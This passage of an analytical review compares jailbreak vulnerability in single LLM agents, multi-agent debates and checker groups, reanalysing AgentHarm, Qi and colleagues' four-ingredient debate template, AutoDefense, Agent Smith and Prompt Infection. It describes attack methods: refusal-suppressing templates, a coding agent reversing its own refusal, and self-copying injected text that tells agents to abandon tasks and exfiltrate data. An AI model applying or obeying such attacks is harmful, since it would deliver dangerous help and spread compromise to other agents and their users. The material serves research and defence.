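A group of agents differs from a chat model in its setting as well as in the number of models. The agents work inside a program that gives them tasks and often tools, and even a single agent may refuse less often in that setting.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 110 basic harmful tasks, expanded to 440 by varying the wording and adding hints. Each task requires the agent to use two to eight simulated tools, such as a search engine or an email account. The *harm score* is the average share of a task's checklist that the agent completes. Fixed rules decide most checks, such as whether the agent called the right tools in the right order, and a model judge decides only narrow points.

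The team took a universal template made for chat models, which sets rules for answering instead of assigning a character, and changed little except its references to the answer format. They adjusted it mainly on one sample task. The template raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%, GPT-4o's from 48.4% to 72.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 15.7% to 56.1%. Llama-3.1-405B's score stayed at 4.3%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 11.1% to 6.6%. Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% without any template, so its score had little room to rise.

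The agents stayed competent under this attack. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not refuse, it scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks and 82.0% on harmless counterparts. Nikolić and colleagues found large losses of accuracy with PAIR, and the difference may be because this template leaves the task unchanged. Taking the best of five attempts raised GPT-4o's harm score from 70.7% to 83.7%, with no second agent involved.

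Andriushchenko and colleagues also wrote similar requests that a chat model could answer without tools, which makes it possible to compare the template's effect in the two settings. The table shows refusal rates. (The team reports using 76 tasks, but the percentages fit a set of 44.)

| Model | Agent, direct | Agent, template | Chat, direct | Chat, template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 31.8% |
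| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 29.5% | 95.5% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.4% | 68.2% | 93.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 81.8% | 90.9% | 88.6% | 72.7% |

All four models refused direct requests less often as agents than in chat. For GPT-4o, the template lowered the refusal rate by 40.9 percentage points in both settings, so the gap between them already existed without the template. (Measured in odds, the template had a larger effect on the agent.) For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop was 59 points as an agent and 23 in chat, so the template's effect differed greatly between settings even with only one agent present. For Haiku, the drop was larger in chat. The requests in the two settings were similar but not identical, which could account for some of these differences.

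*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) collects several results in which models were more vulnerable inside an agent than on their own. A browser agent built on GPT-4o complied with 74% of direct harmful requests, compared with 12% in chat. Under a combination of attacks, it complied with all of them. Putting a model inside a coding agent raised attack success by a factor of 1.6 on average. *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) suggests three causes: the program often copies the user's goal into the system prompt, the agent decides on one step at a time rather than planning the whole task, and a growing record of actions and web pages surrounds the request.

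*Breaking the Code* (2025) describes how a single coding agent can reverse its own refusal. The model refuses at first, but the program automatically prompts it to continue. The model then plans its next step, often reinterprets the task as writing an educational demonstration, and produces the code it had refused to write. If the same reversal had occurred in a group of agents, a researcher might well have called it a domino effect.

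The surrounding program can also make an agent safer. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), single agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful tasks when the program had no refusal mechanism. When the program added a separate safety-reasoning step and included refusal as an available action, both agents refused more than 90% of the tasks. A single-model baseline for a group of agents should therefore be one agent in the same kind of program, with the same tools and the same way to refuse.

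### The same attacks on newer models

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) repeated the AgentHarm test on newer models using a similar refusal-suppressing template. These are the harm scores for six of these models.

| Model | Direct request | Template |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 38.9% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.3% | 22.8% |
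| GPT 5.2 | 10.1% | 23.7% |
| GPT 5-mini | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.2% | 4.3% |

DeepSeek 3.2 refused 47.7% of the direct requests but none of the requests that used the template. GPT 5-mini refused more often with the template (70.5%, up from 44.3%), perhaps because it detected the template as an attack. Gemini 3 Pro refused less often with the template (44.9%, down from 61.9%) but was no more harmful.

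Fixed templates have become even less effective against some of the strongest models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested fixed templates, including role-play, in roughly 50,000 attempts against each of three Anthropic models. At most 0.2% of these attempts succeeded according to at least four of the study's five judge models. Other methods did much better, and every model had a success rate above 10% in some part of the tests.

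These models almost always refuse the template, so if working as a group made agents refuse it even modestly less often, the drop would be easy to see. ChatDev, by contrast, ran on GPT-3.5, which hardly refused the template at all.

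## Debate between agents under a rewritten prompt

Tian and colleagues had to rewrite the agents' system prompts, which a customer of a finished service cannot do. In April 2025, Qi and colleagues tested what an ordinary user could do to a multi-agent debate by sending it a single message. They concluded that debates are inherently more fragile than single models and that a suitable template makes them much more so. They gave the debates different role text and more attempts than the single model, but their published scores, prompts and transcripts still show much about where the extra harm came from.

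### The debates and the attacker

The team used four published debate frameworks.

| Framework | Agents | Source of the final answer | End of the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Persona | An "angel" who proposes an answer, a "devil" who challenges it, and a judge | The judge, or a debater's last reply if the judge has not marked a decision | The judge decides, or three rounds pass |
| Exchange of Thoughts | Kitty and Peter, who each solve the problem and compare, and Ben, who combines their work | Ben | Kitty and Peter give nearly the same answer, or three rounds pass |
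| ChatEval | A member of the public, a critic and a scientist | The reply that the agents themselves score highest | A set number of rounds passes |
| AgentVerse | A role assigner, a solver, critics and an evaluator | The evaluator | The evaluator is satisfied, usually after one round |

All the agents in a debate ran on the same model, either GPT-4o (November 2024 version), GPT-4 (January 2024), GPT-3.5 (November 2023) or DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025).

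The requests came from two public collections. Harmful Generation, a subset of HarmBench, contains openly harmful instructions, and Do Not Answer contains questions that a responsible model should decline. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, but most of its averages are consistent with 57 requests from the first and 200 from the second, with each reply graded five times.

The attacker is a user who knows the agents' roles and speaking order but has no access to the models or the system's safety rules. For the baseline, each model answered the requests alone, with a plain system prompt.

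### The four ingredients

The attacker pastes the harmful request, unaltered, into a template with four ingredients.

- The *story frame* presents the request as the subject of a fictional dispute.
- *Role pressure* gives each debater a part in the story. Some parts demand more detail and another supplies it.
- *Gradual refinement* tells the agents to move from general ideas to specifics over the rounds.
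- *Ornate wording* makes the exercise sound like literary or intellectual inquiry.

Most of these techniques come from attacks on single models. The story frame is standard in fiction templates, and DeepInception also has characters who each contribute to the harmful goal. Qi and colleagues add to role pressure by matching the characters to the real agents, so they wrote a separate version of the template for each framework. Gradual refinement resembles Crescendo, but Crescendo's attacker writes every message, whereas here the attacker uses a single message to ask the agents to escalate by themselves. The ornate wording has no close counterpart among the templates described so far, though it serves much the same purpose as the story.

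The template ends with a tone instruction that discourages apologies. The team does not count this as an ingredient, but it works much like the refusal suppression that Wei and colleagues tested.

All the experiments used the four ingredients together, so they cannot show which ones mattered. None of the debates used an established template, such as DAN or DeepInception, so it is also unknown whether a template tailored to the agents' roles works better than an older one written for a chat window.

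A single model can follow the template's instructions by writing all the characters itself, as it does with DeepInception. But it has only one reply, while the debates have up to three rounds. A fairer baseline for gradual refinement would give the single model several turns.

### How the team measured harm

GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (complete compliance) on a scale like the one in the later version of *DeepInception*. Qi and colleagues derive three measures from these grades:

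- The *process harmfulness score* is the highest grade that any agent receives in any round, averaged over the requests. It measures the worst reply in the debate.
- The *answer harmfulness score* is the average grade of the final answer.
- The *harmfulness diffusion rate* is the share of debates with a final answer graded 3 or more, counting only debates in which at least one reply received a 3 or more.

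The judge received the rewritten prompt rather than the original request, so a vivid story with no usable instructions could earn a high grade for following the prompt. This could inflate the template's scores for both the single model and the debates.

The team also ran a classifier on the final answers. When the debates used the template, it labeled about 30% to 40% of the answers as successful jailbreaks in most debates on GPT-4o and GPT-4, and nearly 80% in some debates on DeepSeek. The paper doesn't report these rates for the single models, so we can't tell from these percentages what the debate added.

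### The four cells

The final-answer grades are the best basis for comparison because each side is graded on a single reply. The table applies the four-cell design to the averages over all models and requests. The debate column is the mean across the four frameworks.

| | One model | Debate, final answer | Debate adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | 1.22 | 2.01 | 0.79 |
| Template | 2.60 | 3.26 | 0.66 |
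| **Template adds** | **1.38** | **1.25** | **Interaction: −0.13** |

The template raised the harmfulness of a single model slightly more than that of a debate. On average, the effects of the template and of debate are therefore roughly additive, and there is no sign that the template exploits debate in particular. The same holds for the worst replies, whose average grade rose from 2.98 to 4.35 with the template.

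These averages hide large differences between the models, though.

| Model | One model, direct | One model, template | Debate, direct | Debate, template | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.21 | 2.50 | 1.83 | 2.96 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4 | 1.25 | 2.97 | 1.85 | 2.94 | −0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 3.42 | +1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.33 | 3.57 | 2.30 | 3.71 | −0.84 |

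For GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, the template had most of its effect on the single model, and putting the model in a debate changed little further. Excluding GPT-3.5, debate adds 0.73 points to the scores for direct requests but only 0.19 to those for requests in the template. With the template, the debate's final answer was milder than the single model's reply in 8 of the 32 combinations of framework, model and request set, which never happened with direct requests.

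Testing the single models with the template would have shown 71% of the average harm found in the debates, with harm measured as points above 1, the grade for a full refusal. The share was 91% for the three newer models together and 15% for GPT-3.5. For direct requests, it was only 22% across all four models.

The margins of error are wider than those the paper reports, which are mostly below 0.01 and appear to cover only the variation between repeated gradings of the same replies. With 57 requests, the choice of requests could shift an average grade by as much as half a point in the worst case. An interaction of −0.13 is therefore not clearly different from zero. The result for GPT-3.5 is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

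### The exception: GPT-3.5

On Harmful Generation, the template barely changed the average grade of GPT-3.5 alone, from 1.00 to 1.01. In the Multi-Persona debate, it raised the average grade of the same model's final answers from 1.96 to 4.58. With the template, final answers in the other three frameworks averaged between 3.13 and 3.53.

GPT-3.5's training may explain why the model resisted the template alone but not in debate, so this may be weaker evidence for the effect of debate than it looks. The November 2023 version used here seems to have learned to recognise the style of jailbreak templates rather than the harm. Shen and colleagues weakened that protection just by adding typing errors, and giving the model a new system prompt and a role could have a similar effect.

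The results for Exchange of Thoughts fit this explanation. Its system prompts describe diligent school students and ask for detailed solutions. They contain no fiction and nothing about harmful topics, yet the score for GPT-3.5's final answers rose to 3.31. Sending the template to GPT-3.5 alone with Kitty's system prompt would show whether the role was enough to make the model comply without the debate.

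Whatever the cause, GPT-3.5 was the safest of the four models when it received the template alone but the second most harmful in debate. A baseline with a plain system prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves in debate. Qi and colleagues conclude that less safe models make less safe debates, a pattern that DeepSeek-V3 fits but GPT-3.5 does not.

### What "from 28.14% to 80.34%" means

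With the template, the average grade of the worst reply rose by about 28% in AgentVerse, 33% in Multi-Persona, 53% in Exchange of Thoughts and 80% in ChatEval. The paper's abstract reports that the attack increased average harmfulness "from 28.14% to 80.34%", which reads as though these were the levels before and after the attack. The introduction gives the same numbers as a range of increases, and the results support that reading.

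By the same calculation, the single model's average grade rose by 113%. The percentage increase was smaller in every debate because the debates started from higher grades.

Percentage increases also depend on where the scale starts. If the scale started at 0 for a refusal instead of 1, the same replies would give increases of 40% for AgentVerse and 136% for ChatEval. The difference in points would not change.

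### Why direct requests did more harm in debate

Even without the template, the debates gave more harmful final answers than the single models. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because role-play weakens the effect of each agent's safety training and the interaction between agents then amplifies the harm.

Three agents debating for three rounds can produce nine replies, and these repeated attempts explain some, but not all, of the rise in the worst reply's score. GPT-4o alone scored 1 on every reply to the direct requests in Harmful Generation. If that means no harmful replies to 57 requests, the true rate of harmful replies could still be about 5%. At that rate, nine independent replies would include a harmful one 38% of the time, and the worst reply would average about 2.5 even if every harmful reply scored 5. The worst reply in the Multi-Persona debate averaged 3.12. The final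 answers also became more harmful, although they are not selected as the worst of many replies.

The system prompts are a more likely cause, because the increase differs so much between frameworks.

| Framework | Final answer, direct | Debate adds | Final answer, template | Debate adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-Persona | 2.20 | 0.98 | 3.73 | 1.13 |
| Exchange of Thoughts | 1.59 | 0.37 | 2.78 | 0.18 |
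| ChatEval | 1.61 | 0.40 | 3.05 | 0.46 |
| AgentVerse | 2.62 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 0.85 |

Multi-Persona's prompts already contain some of the template's elements. The angel must treat a sensitive question as fiction or ethical reflection, the devil must demand more precision and offer a more detailed answer, and the judge must never refuse. All three are also asked to reply safely, which they have to reconcile with their other instructions. A "direct request" to this debate therefore comes with a story frame and role pressure before the attacker adds anything.

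AgentVerse, by contrast, instructs the solver to avoid fiction. But its role assigner recruits experts on whatever topic the request is about. This resembles persona modulation, except that the framework picks the suitable character for every user. The evaluator checks whether the answer is relevant, accurate, complete and clear, but its prompt doesn't mention the possibility that the agents should have declined the request.

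AgentVerse also places the user's question inside the agents' system prompts, at least as printed in the paper. If it ran with those prompts, an ordinary user's text was in a position normally reserved for the operator, and Wei and colleagues found that a role-play template can be much more effective there. AgentVerse usually stopped after one round, so a long debate cannot explain why it had the most harmful answers to direct requests.

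### Whether harm grew or spread during the debates

The worst grade in each round rose over the debate in most configurations, which is the main evidence that interaction amplifies harm. With Multi-Persona on GPT-4o, for example, it rose from about 2.2 in the first round to 3.2 in the last.

However, the later averages include only the debates that were still running. Suppose that 60 of 100 debates end after the first round because every agent refuses, which earns a grade of 1, while the other 40 have a worst grade of 3 in every round. The average rises from 1.8 in the first round to 3.0 in the second, although no agent has become more harmful. In one published transcript, three GPT-4o agents refused a direct request in nearly the same words, and the program counted this as a consensus and ended the debate. Following only the debates that reached the third round would show whether their grades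 rose.

The diffusion rate ranged from 35% to 65% across the frameworks for direct requests and from 72% to 88% with the template. The team interprets it as the probability that harmful content spreads to the final answer, but the agent that writes that answer may have produced the same content without reading the other replies. If some requests always got harmful replies from every agent and the rest never got any, the diffusion rate would be 100% even if no agent influenced another.

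The paper includes five transcripts of successful attacks, at least one for each framework. In all of them, the first agent to answer the request gave harmful help before it had read any other agent's answer. The examples are hand-picked, so they do not show how often this happened, but none of these attacks required one agent to corrupt another. In the Multi-Persona transcript, the DeepSeek agent playing the angel also wrote lines for the devil and the judge in its opening reply.

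The later rounds did sometimes make the answers more harmful. In the same transcript, where the user had asked for malicious software, the devil criticised the angel's answer as vague and added more technical detail each time. A single model told to criticise and improve its own answer might have done the same.

That debate also shows how the surrounding program can determine the final answer. In the first round, the judge declared that nobody should write such software. Under the framework's published rules, this should have ended the debate with a safe answer, but the program continued. The judge's later replies repeated much of the harmful content while condemning its use, and did not mark a decision in the required format. After the third round, the program defaulted to the devil's last reply as the final answer. The answer harmfulness score is based on this reply as the debate's outcome,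 although no evaluator had chosen it.

### A later test with neutral roles

The closest later test used a different attack and avoided most of the problems with role text. In *MADBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents identical instructions, so none played an angel, devil or topic expert. The agents answered independently, then revised their answers once after reading each other's replies. An orchestrator then wrote the final answer. As a control, a single agent received the same attack through the same route.

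The team took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and added text meant to get past the model's safety training. The attack succeeded on 2.38% of the requests in debate, 0.88 times the single agent's rate. At face value, debate was slightly safer than the single agent, whereas Qi and colleagues found that debate increased harm.

The difference is too small to mean much. A count out of 100 cannot give 2.38%, so the team probably excluded some requests. Two successful attacks out of 84 would give that rate, and the single agent's implied rate of about 2.7% fits two out of 74. In that case, each system failed twice, and the rates differ only because the number of requests counted differs. Liu and colleagues dismiss two other ratios in their study as noise because they come from at most two tasks on each side.

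The two studies may not disagree much. In the earlier experiments, GPT-4o's final answers to direct requests from Harmful Generation averaged 1.00 alone, 1.15 in Exchange of Thoughts and 1.10 in ChatEval, so debate added little in these two frameworks, which use fairly neutral roles. The average rose much more in Multi-Persona, to 1.73. Liu and colleagues did not use the four-ingredient template, so their results cannot show whether it would still work with neutral roles.

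Neither of these experiments combined different models in a debate, but *RedDebate* (2025) did. In its debates, gpt-oss refused unsafe prompts and then contributed little to the discussion, while other models continued to refine their replies. In one debate, R1 kept producing harmful content after receiving the refusal. The safe model did not make the other one safe, so a baseline for a mixed debate has to include a separate test of each model.

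## When a group resists better than one model

In the debates that Qi and colleagues attacked, every agent received the attack text and had to help answer it. A group can instead check what a model has written. In *AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), three agents inspected GPT-3.5's replies before the user saw them, which cut the success rate of a jailbreak from 55.74% to 7.95%. Even debate can reduce harm when a compromised agent is paired with one that isn't compromised.

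### Agents that check a draft reply

In AutoDefense, one model writes a draft reply to the attacker's message. The program passes the draft and a content policy to three agents that never receive the message. The first agent describes the intention behind the draft. The second infers which plain request could have produced it, because a request without its jailbreak template may trigger the agents' own safety training. The third uses both analyses to accept or reject the draft. If it rejects the draft, the user gets a fixed refusal instead.

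Zeng and colleagues attacked the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with combined prefix injection and refusal suppression. They asked each of Shen and colleagues' 390 questions five times and counted a reply as a success if a GPT-4 judge graded it 4 or 5. The checking agents ran on Llama-2-13B.

A single agent that carried out all three steps in one reply cut the attack success rate to 9.44%, so one checker accounts for 46.3 of the 47.8 percentage points that the group removed. Self Defense, a simpler filter that also asks a model whether a reply is harmful, lowered the rate only to 43.64%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this gap to their step-by-step analysis. The right baseline for a group of checkers is therefore one model with one well-instructed checker.

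The group had fewer false alarms, rejecting 6.76% of 1,000 ordinary replies to everyday requests, compared with 9.24% for the single agent. False alarms could be more common on sensitive topics. The group took about 7 seconds per reply, while the single agent took 3. But the group's advantage depended on which model did the checking, as these results for six of the nine models show.

| Checking model | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False alarms, one agent | False alarms, three agents |
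| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
| Vicuna-33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| Llama-2-70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.31% | 22.82% | 3.98% | 0.60% |

Only Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-33B improved on both measures. With the other two Llama models, three agents blocked more harmful replies than one agent did, but also more harmless ones. With the remaining five models, including three not in the table, three agents blocked fewer of both. Averaged over all nine models, attack success was 14.6% with one agent and 15.4% with three. Dividing the work seems mainly to have made the filter stricter or more lenient, depending on the model.

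AutoDefense also worked against fiction and role-play. It cut DeepInception's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 36% to 2%. On Vicuna-13B, it cut the success rate of AIM, the Machiavelli template, from 64.87% to 5.38%, though a single checker did just as well (5.23%).

Some of the blocked replies were barely harmful. In one example from *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5 listed some well-known shares to invest in. The single agent accepted the list, but the group rejected it as unlicensed financial advice, which the paper presents as a success. The models are also old, and the paper calls for testing such defences on newer models and more attacks.

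### A sound partner in a debate

Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, had two agents answer each of 100 harmful messages, then revise their answers twice after reading each other's. The messages came from Anthropic's published collection of red-team attacks. They compromised an agent by making its reply begin with an agreement to help, and instructed uncompromised agents to be harmless.

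The clearest results come from two versions of Llama-2-7B, the safety-trained chat model and an "uncensored" one in which further training had undone much of the safety training. Every compromised agent in the table is the uncensored version. The scores are a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a reply is offensive.

| Arrangement | Agent scored | First answer | After two revisions |
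| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compromised agent revising alone | Compromised | 0.621 | 0.527 |
| Compromised agent and sound chat model | Compromised | 0.620 | 0.426 |
| | Sound | 0.279 | 0.358 |
| Compromised agent and sound uncensored model | Compromised | 0.621 | 0.435 |
| | Sound | 0.352 | 0.406 |
| Two compromised agents | First | 0.619 | 0.519 |
| | Second | 0.619 | 0.532 |

The compromised agent's score fell by 0.194 when its partner was the sound chat model and by 0.094 when it revised alone, so about half the improvement came from revising. Two compromised agents working together improved about as much as one revising alone, so the extra benefit came from what the sound partner wrote rather than from having a partner.

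The sound agent got worse, however. The chat model scored 0.273 without a debate, better than either agent at the end of one. A developer who knew which agent was sound would do better to use it alone. Debate could still help when nobody knows which agent an attacker has compromised. (On a second, less accurate classifier, the sound chat model hardly changed.)

A partner also needs to be actively safe. When the team paired a compromised agent with one that had no safety instructions, both running on OpenAI's older text-davinci-003, the compromised agent's score rose from 0.672 to 0.826 and its partner's from 0.198 to 0.671. The partner's 0.198 is for its first answer, which it gave before reading the other agent's. Tian and colleagues called this spread of harm a domino effect.

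An offensiveness score can miss harmful help, because a model can explain a crime politely. In the paper's example of a successful correction, the compromised agent first listed crimes and resources for committing them. After reading its partner's refusal, it dropped the list and urged caution but still agreed to help.

### One compromised agent in a team of seven

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied an attack that has to pass from agent to agent. It simulated a research laboratory with seven agents, including a manager and an operator who controls a robot. The attacker sent a malicious message to one of the other five agents to try to make the robot cause an explosion. Across five OpenAI models and 180 runs, the undefended teams avoided the explosion 76.7% of the time.

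The team tried two kinds of defence on every agent. One was a safety instruction in the system prompt. The other was a "vaccine", a false memory of safely handling an unrelated malicious request. Each had a passive version, which encouraged the agent to refuse, and an active version, which also encouraged it to stop the request from spreading.

Peigné and colleagues measured how much their defenses reduced cooperation by giving individual agents odd but harmless requests while they worked and counting how many the agents accepted.

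| Defence | Runs without the explosion | Odd harmless requests accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both instructions prevented every explosion but made the teams much less cooperative. Acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1% with the passive instruction and 16.7% with the active one. On GPT-3.5, the share of safe runs fell from 86.1% to 72.2% and 66.7%, so the instructions seem to have backfired, although each figure is based on only 36 runs.

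The active memory gave the best protection with no measured loss of collaboration. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses "multi-agent security tax" as a general name for the trade-off between security and collaboration, but in these experiments only the instructions reduced collaboration. The memories might have reduced it in ways the test missed, since accepting a strange request is only one part of working together. The memories also resemble the in-context defence that made Llama-2 refuse a plain request for science fiction, so other models may react less well to them.

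The experiment has no single-agent baseline. Peigné and colleagues never sent the malicious message directly to the robot operator, because they thought the operator would very likely comply. If they were right, even an undefended team is safer than the operator alone, since other agents might stop the message before it reaches the operator.

### Stopping spread between agents

Some 2026 defences try to stop harmful content as it moves between agents. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, tested one against Agent Smith, an attack in which agents pass on a malicious image. They used 128 agents, each with its own album of images to draw on, which talked in pairs for 64 rounds. Without a defence, every agent eventually became infected.

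An earlier defence, Cowpox, spreads a "cure" image that agents retrieve in preference to the malicious one. With Cowpox, 94.5% to 100% of agents still became infected at some point, though in the published example the number of current infections later fell to zero. The cure also made the agents more alike, because they all kept retrieving the same image. By the last round, the variety of images retrieved over the run was 41% to 60% of that in an unattacked group. This undermines the purpose of using many agents, which is to get different contributions from them.

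Ma and colleagues use this loss of variety as a warning sign. Before talking to another agent, each agent simulates conversations between several invented personas. If the personas all retrieve the same image and give similar replies, the program treats the agent as infected. It then either deletes the newest image in the agent's album or repeatedly halves the album to find the malicious one. With this defence, at most 5.47% of agents ever became infected, and in most tests none did.

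The method's main drawbacks are that it roughly doubled the time needed and made mistakes. In a separate test with 800 agents, it wrongly flagged about 6% to 7% of healthy ones, and when it cleaned infected albums, it kept only 80.6% of the harmless images. It preserved the full variety of retrieved images on the main model but only 54% on another, InternVL2. The infection rates listed for InternVL2 and InstructBLIP are identical in every comparison, which suggests a copying error and weakens the evidence that the method works across models.

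A group can also limit the damage when it combines its agents' answers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) proposes choosing the reply that is most similar to a sufficiently large share of the others. This method resisted every attack tested, while attacks on existing methods succeeded up to 100% of the time. However, the attacks were meant to cause wrong answers, not harmful ones, and the method assumes that most agents are sound. In a typical debate, a jailbreak template from the user reaches every agent, so the chosen reply could be harmful.

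No single defence seems to cover every threat. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that checking each action cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points on coding tasks but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents.

### When a group protects

One difference between these groups and the more harmful debates is who writes the final answer. AutoDefense can only pass the draft or replace it with a refusal. If the draft is harmful with probability *p*, and the checkers miss a share *m* of harmful drafts, the final rate is

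*p* × *m*,

which can never exceed *p*. In the main experiment, *m* was about 14% (7.95 / 55.74). A debate has no such limit, since even the devil's last reply can become the final answer. Wang and colleagues tested different ways of combining the same agents' answers, but only for wrong answers. That the same holds for harmful replies is an inference. A safe final answer also proves little about earlier steps, as Mia and colleagues found.

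The agents' task probably matters too. AutoDefense's agents judge whether a reply is acceptable, whereas the devil agent in Multi-Persona asks for more detail and AgentVerse's evaluator checks only quality. This is again an inference, because these systems differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the model, the attack and the message order the same, and change only whether the second agent is told to check the answer or improve it.

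There is better evidence that it matters whether an attack reaches every agent. Chern and colleagues varied this while keeping the model the same. A compromised agent ended at 0.435 with an uncompromised partner and at 0.519 or 0.532 with a compromised one. It is less clear that checkers should never see the user's message. Zeng and colleagues did not test their own agents with the user's message included, but the classifier Llama Guard let through 21.28% of attacks when it saw both the message and the reply, and 29.44% when it saw only the reply. However, a classifier may be less likely than a chat model to follow a template's instructions.

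Using different models seems to matter less than one might expect. The compromised Llama agent improved almost as much when its sound partner ran on the same uncensored model as when the partner ran on the safety-trained chat model. Among single checkers of GPT-3.5's replies, GPT-3.5 itself was the most effective, cutting attack success to 7.44%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models have separate signals for harm and refusal. Some models are much worse at checking, though. Vicuna-33B, for example, let through 28.31% of the attacks. Ma and colleagues ran all the agents in each group on the same model, so their results cannot show whether mixing models would slow an infection.

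## Multi-agent failures that a single-model test cannot show

A single-model test usually sends one message and grades one reply. It cannot show harmful text spreading from agent to agent, or a command gaining authority because another agent passed it on. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to inject instructions into a group of agents. These attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time on a six-agent system, and four changes to the system's design cut that rate to 4.2%. The paper argues that such a failure "cannot occur in single-model systems".

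A single-model test cannot show the route an attack takes through a group of agents, but the same text might also have worked on one model alone. How well a single-model test predicts a multi-agent failure depends partly on how the failure starts. Some attacks on groups begin as a jailbreak template does, with an input that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In others, no agent receives a request that looks like something it should refuse.

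### Attacks that copy themselves

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated large populations of agents that chat in pairs about pictures. In every round, the program randomly picks half of the agents as questioners and pairs each with one of the rest. The questioner writes a short plan, retrieves the picture in its album that best fits the plan, and sends that picture with a question. The other agent replies and adds the picture to its own album. An album normally holds ten pictures and drops the oldest when it is full.

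The attacker uses an optimiser with white-box access to alter one picture slightly, so that the album search selects it whatever the plan, the questioner asks a harmful question on seeing it, and the answerer gives a harmful reply. The attacker then puts the picture in one agent's album. After an exchange, the answerer also has the picture and will pass it on when it becomes the questioner.

Let *c* be the share of agents that carry the picture, *β* the chance that a questioner who carries it passes it to an answerer who doesn't, and *γ* the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. Then

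next *c* = (1 − *γ*)*c* + *βc*(1 − *c*) / 2.

The division by 2 reflects the fact that only half of the agents ask questions. If *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the picture spreads until the share of carriers reaches 1 − 2*γ*/*β*. Otherwise it dies out. With *β* = 0.8 and *γ* = 0.1, for example, the share settles at 75%, but if *γ* were raised to 0.4, the picture would eventually disappear. The defence by Ma and colleagues raises *γ* by deleting the picture from albums.

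If every questioner passes the picture on and nobody loses it, the number of carriers at first grows by half each round. A population a thousand times larger then takes only about 17 more rounds to infect. (Gu and colleagues put this at 14, because they use a continuous approximation that grows a little faster.)

In a test with 256 agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that accepts images, the picture had made 17% of the agents produce the attacker's exact text by round 8, 89% by round 16 and 99.5% by round 24. The paper's best-known result is the near-total infection of a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. According to a caption, this began with a picture in a single agent's album, but according to the main text, the team put it in 1,024 albums to save computation. By the equation above, starting from one agent would have taken about 17 rounds longer, which is still very fast.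 The picture also spread through a population in which half of the agents ran on a different model, although the optimiser had access to both models.

Gu and colleagues also tried a text prompt that asked agents to spread harmful content, and a picture with instructions written on it. Neither could jailbreak even one agent, and neither spread, so a single-agent test would have predicted both failures. The same test would have shown that the altered picture works on one agent, but not the scale of the damage. An attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round reaches only 32 of the 256 agents in 32 rounds.

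Success on one agent also does not guarantee that the harm will spread. In some runs with a smaller alteration to the picture, it still passed easily from agent to agent, but many agents carrying it did not produce the exact harmful text. Some wrote similar text, which the team's strict scoring did not count.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) made a text that copies itself between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The text is hidden in a document or email and contains instructions for the agent to drop its task, do a new one suited to its tools, and repeat the whole text in its output so that the next agent reads it. It also includes a field for collecting data. This attack is closer to a jailbreak template than an altered image is, because it needs only black-box access and relies on the model following instructions.

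Lee and Tiwari arranged agents in a chain and compared a self-copying attack text with a control, which had an instruction for the first agent to pass on but did not copy itself. When every agent could read the full message history, the self-copying text's success rate for scams, malicious links and altered content was 13.92% higher on GPT-4o and 209% higher on GPT-3.5. For data theft, which requires several agents to cooperate, the control did better by 8.48% on average once there were more than three agents, because copying the text was another step that could fail. When agents saw only part of the history, the control often failed to get past the second agent, so self-copying mattered most where the system restricted communication.

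The experiment also shows that a refusal rate can mislead. GPT-3.5 resisted infection better than GPT-4o overall, but mostly because it was less able to carry out the attack. When the copying attack failed on GPT-4o, the model had ignored the malicious text in 66% of cases. GPT-3.5 did so in only 9% of its failures, and more often did nothing or garbled the copy. A test that counted deliberate refusals would have ranked GPT-4o as the safer model to use in a chain.

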